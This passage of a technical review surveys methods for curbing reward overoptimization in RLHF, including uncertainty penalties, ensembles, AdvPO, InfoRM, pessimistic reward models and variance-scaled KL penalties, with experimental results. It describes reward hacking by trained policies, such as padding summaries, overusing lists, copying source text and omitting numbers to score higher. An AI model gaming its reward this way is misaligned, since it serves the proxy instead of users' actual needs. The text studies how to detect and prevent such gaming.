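Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, went further in simplifying the estimate. A reward model's last step multiplies an embedding $e(x,y)$, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, by a vector of weights $\phi$. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining makes the embeddings useful across a wide range of text, while $\phi$ depends entirely on the preference data. They therefore estimate uncertainty about $\phi$ alone:

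$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_j e_j e_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over all the responses in the preference data. This has the same form as the Laplace standard deviation, because the gradient of $\phi^\top e$ with respect to $\phi$ is $e$. It works with any reward model that has already been through training, and $M^{-1}$ needs computing only once.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the true reward differs from the learned one by at most $U$ plus a constant. The guarantee for pessimistic training requires a bound of this sort. But the proof assumes an infinitely wide network. In practice, they chose $b$ by trying four values of $b^2$ and picking the one that kept uncertainty stable and gave good validation rewards.

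The matrix $M$ also gives lower uncertainty than the Laplace curvature $H$ in some directions. If both responses in every training pair were equally polite, the comparisons would carry no information about the value of politeness. The data would add no curvature to $H$ in that direction, so the uncertainty would stay high. $M$ adds up the embeddings of individual responses, so it would give low uncertainty for politeness if the training responses covered that direction well.

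The larger change is in how the policy uses the uncertainty. Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO) defines a confidence region, the set of all $\phi$ close enough to the trained $\hat\phi$ to be plausible, and trains the policy against the worst member of that set:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi^\top e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi^\top e(x,y_{\text{ref}})] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

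Here $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference response, such as the answer annotators preferred. The inner minimization has an exact solution, which subtracts $b\sqrt{\Delta^\top M^{-1}\Delta}$ from the average reward, where $\Delta$ is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses.

A per-response penalty subtracts a separate worst-case error from each response's score, even when no single $\phi$ could produce all those errors at once. Suppose that a policy writes two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ only in one uncertain direction, where their values are +1 and −1. An error in that entry of $\phi$ overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount, so the average reward is still correct. A per-response penalty lowers both scores anyway, but AdvPO without reference responses subtracts nothing for that direction because the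 average embedding there is zero. By the triangle inequality, the AdvPO penalty without references never exceeds the average per-response penalty. The drawback is that errors on different prompts can also cancel, and a user who receives an overrated answer isn't helped by someone else receiving an underrated one.

During training, AdvPO lowers the scores of responses whose embeddings point in the uncertain direction the policy has already drifted, and raises the scores of those that point the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues used a gold reward model to evaluate AdvPO and PPO, with 30% of the labels flipped and no KL penalty. PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed much closer to the starting model.

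They then trained policies with 7 billion parameters on real human preferences, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) conversations and the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and three people decided the pairs where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first method in each row, and the rest are ties.

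| Comparison | HH wins–losses | TL;DR wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty vs. PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with references | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO vs. per-response penalty | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without references | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

The per-response penalty in the table uses the same last-layer uncertainty as AdvPO, but the fourth row doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case objective because only AdvPO also had reference responses. On TL;DR, adding references to plain PPO cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and removing them from AdvPO made it much worse. Comparing AdvPO without references to the per-response penalty would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

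The samples were also small, with 200 prompts for HH and 100 for TL;DR. The margins have a standard error of about 5 points on HH and 8 to 10 on TL;DR, so AdvPO's lead over PPO with references on TL;DR could be due to chance. The researchers also chose AdvPO's final model partly by checking that its uncertainty had stopped rising, while they chose PPO's by validation reward alone. Some of AdvPO's advantage over plain PPO may come from that extra check.

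### Which estimators are accurate and calibrated

Most of these methods came with tests against only a few rivals. In February 2026 a group at ETH Zurich published a broader comparison, *RewardUQ* (2026), which covers four estimators:

- an ensemble of 20 small output networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of a network's last layer 20 times and measures how much the reward changes;
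- a Bayesian linear head, which applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer only.

The last of these is close to AdvPO's estimate, but its curvature matrix uses the differences between paired responses, as $H$ does. The comparison leaves out Laplace-LoRA itself.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets, with language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. Each estimator gives a response an interval around its score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With $T$ correct predictions, of which $C_T$ are confident, and $F$ wrong ones, of which $C_F$ are confident, the main measure is

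$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

For example, a model scores about 0.30 if it gets 70 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 30 wrong, 10 of them confidently.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three training sets. The starting network mattered more than the estimator. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. When it was a general-purpose model, the LoRA ensemble and dropout did better, presumably because they can adapt the embeddings to the task. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

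The methods differed little in calibration. The expected calibration error of the predictions was typically below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the interval bounds was typically below 0.04. This similarity is partly because the researchers chose each method's settings only from those that had passed a calibration threshold on a validation set. The error for the bounds is also easy to keep low, since an interval wide enough to include every plausible probability has no error.

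*RewardUQ* gives some support to the single-model approach, since it shows that one Bayesian output layer can match or beat an ensemble on ordinary comparisons. It includes no policy training, so it can't show which estimator would best restrain a policy optimized for high scores.

### Distance from the starting model's responses

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also use distance in feature space, but they first train the reward model to have simpler features. Their model, InfoRM, maps each response to a short random vector $s$, its latent representation, and calculates the reward from $s$. The training objective favors accurate predictions of the annotators' choices and penalizes the KL divergence between the distribution of $s$ and a standard Gaussian. Keeping any information about a response moves the distribution of $s$ away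 from that Gaussian and increases the penalty, so the network tends to keep only the information that helps predict preferences. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that InfoRM relied less on length.

To turn distance into a penalty, the researchers collect responses from the starting model and calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$ of their latent representations. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a response becomes

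$$r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift in each direction relative to the standard deviation of the starting model's responses in that direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 where the standard deviation is 0.1, but as 0.5 where it is 1.

The formula resembles AdvPO's $U$, but it measures distance from the starting model's responses rather than from the reward model's training data. In that respect it is closer to a KL penalty than to an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, although Miao and colleagues present a proof that it is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the latent space. It has two advantages over the KL penalty. It can't become a bonus, because a distance is never negative, and it doesn't penalize the policy for rewording an answer if the latent representation stays the same.

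Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge and no gold reward. On Llama2-7B, InfoRM with the distance penalty beat an uncertainty-weighted ensemble on helpfulness prompts by 50.3% to 15.9%, and the rest were ties. InfoRM without the penalty beat the same ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the new reward model. The penalty's own effect is clearest in direct comparisons of InfoRM with and without it. Across the four models, the version with the penalty led by 3 to 12 points on helpfulness prompts and by 15 to 26 points on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some overoptimization.

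The penalty depends on InfoRM's features. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were repetitive, off-topic or excessively cautious. The flagged responses lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's latent space, while normal responses did not. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were not a reliable sign of such faults. Laplace-LoRA and AdvPO rely on the features of ordinary reward models, but they measure distance from the preference data instead. The finding therefore doesn't test them directly, though it shows that a response can be unusual in a reward model's features without being bad.

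## Errors the penalty misses and good responses it suppresses

An uncertainty penalty works only if the reward model is uncertain where it overestimates reward, which Singha assumes is the case. Singha's method cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds with simulated annotators, so the result is little evidence about language models.

### How well disagreement predicts error

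Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, directly measured how well disagreement within an ensemble tracks its error. They trained one reward model on a large set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the data, with labels sampled from those predictions, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between the ensemble's error and its members' disagreement was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

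Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because uncertainty determines only the typical size of an error. Suppose errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation usually varies between responses by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Knowing that standard deviation exactly would then give a correlation of only about 0.4. The low measured correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the penalty than it looks. But Gleave and Irving also used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next, and this worked no better than choosing at random.

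The test used ordinary summaries, not the output of a policy trained against the ensemble. Such training could further weaken the link between disagreement and error. Maximizing a penalized reward favors responses with a high average score and little disagreement, including those that all members overrate by similar amounts.

Hahami and colleagues blame part of the poor calibration on the labels. A response that 51% of people prefer and one that 99% prefer can both enter the training data as simple wins. They suggest recording the strength of each preference and training with a loss that uses it. Gleave and Irving suspected a different cause, that their ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

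### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewards

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Each model had a different random seed, which also changed the sample of text it saw. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Their scores differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining 2.35. An ensemble whose members share pretraining would therefore detect less than half of the overestimate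 that differently pretrained models reveal.

With the largest reward models, the highest-scoring of 64 summaries beat the starting model's output 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons.

Subtracting the standard deviation from an ensemble's mean reward rarely helped. In 12 best-of-n comparisons, covering two tasks, three model sizes and both kinds of ensemble, it beat the mean alone three times, by at most one percentage point. All three wins were on TL;DR with the two smaller model sizes. The largest loss was 1.9 points, on assistant conversations with the largest models.

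Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The table shows the larger judge's average reward when Eisenstein and colleagues used the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty they tried with those models.

| Reward used in training | Assistant conversations | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.35 | −1.78 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 0.04 | −1.31 |
| Same pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 0.24 | −1.19 |
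| Different pretraining, mean | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| Different pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 0.64 | −0.96 |

The penalty helped when the ensemble members shared the same pretraining and hurt when they did not. Varying the pretraining made a bigger difference than the penalty on both tasks.

Even the most varied ensembles rewarded some of the same exploits. In the preference data for assistant conversations, about 8% of responses contained lists. After training, this rose to about 50% for the ensemble's policy and for policies trained on three of its five members. On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. When trained for factual consistency on news summaries, all the policies instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

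These exploits have different origins. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the data gave no obvious reason to favor them, yet several reward models favored them anyway. An ensemble ought to disagree in such a case, but Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. They measured the exploits with the plain mean, so the results don't show exactly what a penalty would have done, but a penalty on disagreement does little to discourage a habit that most members reward.

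Coste and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion than Eisenstein and colleagues partly because the same gold reward model produced their labels and scored the results. If the gold model and the proxies both score lists too highly, adding lists counts as an improvement in the evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and added a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data. Its judgments showed more overoptimization than those of the judge trained on that data. They also trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues instead tracked reward and divergence during training, when a policy may not yet have found the exploits available to it.

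### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

In the earlier example, the five reward models score a third response, C, at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, but its true quality is 0. Each score is one point higher than the same model's score for response A. A and C therefore have the same variance, 0.004, and any penalty on disagreement subtracts the same amount from both. C ranks first under the mean, the minimum and both penalties. Raising $\lambda$ only increases its lead over B, the response the models disagreed on.

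Afrin and Shihab work out how shared errors affect an ensemble on average. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $s^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $p$. Then

$$\text{variance of the ensemble mean's error} = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,p\right)$$

$$\text{expected disagreement} = s^2\,(1-p)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

The variance of the ensemble mean's error and the expected disagreement among its members always add up to $s^2$, the error variance of each model. With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the mean's error has a variance of $0.84s^2$ and the expected disagreement is only $0.16s^2$. With uncorrelated errors, the figures are $0.2s^2$ and $0.8s^2$. The ensemble that disagrees more is safer because more of its members' errors cancel in the average.

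Correlation between errors also increases the damage from best-of-n sampling. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the expected overestimate of the selected response is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the mean. For $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is about $1.7s$ if the errors are uncorrelated and $3.4s$ if their correlation is 0.8.

These formulas describe averages over responses, while a penalty compares one response with another. The penalty can still work if shared errors tend to be large on the same responses as individual errors, which the formulas neither require nor rule out.

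Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot settle the matter. Write each model's score as true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. Choose any function $h$ of the responses whose average is zero, add it to the quality and subtract it from every error:

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores, including disagreement. Scores of about 2.0 for response C fit a quality of 2 with no shared error just as well as a quality of 0 with a shared error of 2. Choosing between these explanations requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

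Afrin and Shihab tested five real reward models by using them to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a benchmark where a program can check the final answer. They got a correct answer on 13 problems with the uncertainty penalty and on 12 with the plain mean. About 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The full ensemble beat single models by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The answers came from a weak 360-million-parameter model that got only 3% of them right, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the penalty.

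### Whether distance from the data can help

The proof covers methods that use only the scores. Laplace-LoRA and AdvPO also use the reward model's internal features and its training data, so the proof as stated does not apply to them. If response C is unlike anything in the comparisons, these methods can assign it high uncertainty even when five reward models agree about it.

Distance from the training data can show where a large reward model error is possible, but not whether there is one or in which direction. Suppose $h$ is zero on every response in the training data and nonzero elsewhere. Adding $h$ to the true quality changes the reward model's error on those other responses, but not the training comparisons or anything the model learns from them. Distance also can't reveal errors the model learns from the data. If annotators consistently overrate confident answers, a confident answer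 may be close to the training data and still get too high a score.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, provide evidence that distance from ordinary responses can catch errors in a single reward model, where there is no disagreement between models to measure. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model being sampled. The penalty is a multiple of the network's prediction error on a new response, which indicates how unusual that response is. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, accuracy without the penalty peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

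Most of that gain came from choosing typical answers. Ignoring the reward and picking the answer with the lowest prediction error gave 80.3%. On a harder set of reasoning problems, the reward model alone reached 1.7%, the combination 11.0% and the prediction error alone 22.1%. Typicality may be a good guide in mathematics because correct solutions tend to resemble one another, but it is less likely to be a good guide for creative writing or advice. The choice of features also mattered. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, a version that predicted the output of a random network reached 74.9% at best with 512 answers, against 81.0% with the reward model's features.

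### The cost of caution

A penalty can also suppress good responses, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledged for UP-RLHF. In the five-model example, if the three models that gave response B a score of 3 are right, choosing A instead loses two points of quality. A stronger penalty makes such losses more likely and does not help with C. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, so many of the responses that are heavily penalized for disagreement must have small errors.

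Ono and colleagues found the clearest measured losses on TL;DR. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that ordinary KL penalties can also exclude good policies. They propose making the reward model itself pessimistic so that the policy needs no penalty.

Their method, PET, takes a trained reward model and fine-tunes it further. At each step, they draw 64 responses to a prompt and find the one that the current reward model scores highest, $y_{\text{best}}$. They then adjust the reward model to reduce

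$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{best}})] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})] + w\,L(r)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from a reference policy, $L$ is the usual loss on the annotators' comparisons and $w$ is its weight. The first two terms lower the score of whatever the reward model currently likes best. The loss stops this from going too far, because the model must still predict the comparisons.

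PET uses no estimate of uncertainty, so it could lower the score of response C even though five reward models agree about it. This works only if the comparisons don't support the high score. If annotators preferred long summaries, a model that stopped rewarding length would predict their choices less accurately, and the loss would penalize the change.

Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies on TL;DR with PPO and used a 32-billion-parameter language model to compare the policies' summaries with human ones. The table gives win rates as percentages, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets.

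| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. That policy had moved very far from the starting model, so high divergence doesn't always mean overoptimization. Xu and colleagues conclude that PET makes the KL penalty unnecessary. But its advantage over the ordinary method with a KL penalty is only 0.6 points, so on this task PET is better described as an alternative than an improvement. On a second task, writing positive movie reviews, PET scored 98.3 against 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The model that labeled the training data also graded these reviews, so the evaluation could not count annotator bias as an error.

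### Scaling the KL penalty by the variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the reward unchanged and make the KL penalty stronger where the reward is uncertain:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the reward. The policy that maximizes this expression is

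$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\mu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Banerjee and colleagues give a simpler formula without $\mu$, which would make the result depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards.) If one response is extremely uncertain and the others are not, its probability settles at about 37% of its starting value. Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward can push that probability almost to zero, so this method is gentler on unusual responses that may be good.

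Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with this variance-aware method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of policy and reward model. With GPT-2 as the policy and an ensemble of ten reward models, 29% of the ordinary policies ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. In the other six combinations, this risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. The average reward did not change significantly in any of them.

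The theory assumes that every reward equals the true reward plus independent noise that averages zero, which excludes shared errors like the one in response C. Six of the seven experiments have the same limitation, because a language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was a random draw from that range, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. Only the GPT-2 experiment used a separate judge.

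The lower risk may also come from a stronger KL penalty overall. In the published algorithm, ordinary PPO has a KL coefficient of 1, while the variance-aware version uses $\sigma^2$. On a 1-to-100 scale, a range only four points wide gives a variance above 1. Comparing the method with a constant coefficient of the same average size would show whether varying the coefficient between responses matters.

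### More varied judges and outside checks

Combining reward models from different developers is cheaper than pretraining several language models from scratch, but the combined models' errors are not fully independent. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

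Evidence from current large models suggests the same, though it concerns judging, not policy training. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 analysis by Guneet Kohli in which nine frontier language models from seven families together provided only about two independent votes. Their own generators were small, and they say it has not been established that their results extend to frontier-size ones.

An outside check on quality can supply the information that the scores lack, but it has its own errors. If the check underrates a response, every reward model appears to overrate that response. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab use two checks whose errors are independent. They multiply each model's error relative to one check by its error relative to the other, then average the products, so the checks' own errors cancel. In simulations where the true variance of the ensemble mean's error was 0.625, this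 method's estimate was within 0.002 of that value.

Independent checks are hard to find outside tasks with verifiable answers. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them measured quality poorly on the latter. Even on GSM8K, where one check was the exact answer, 80 problems were too few to guarantee anything useful about the ensemble's errors, because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61 while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. Afrin and Shihab calculate that reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs of responses.
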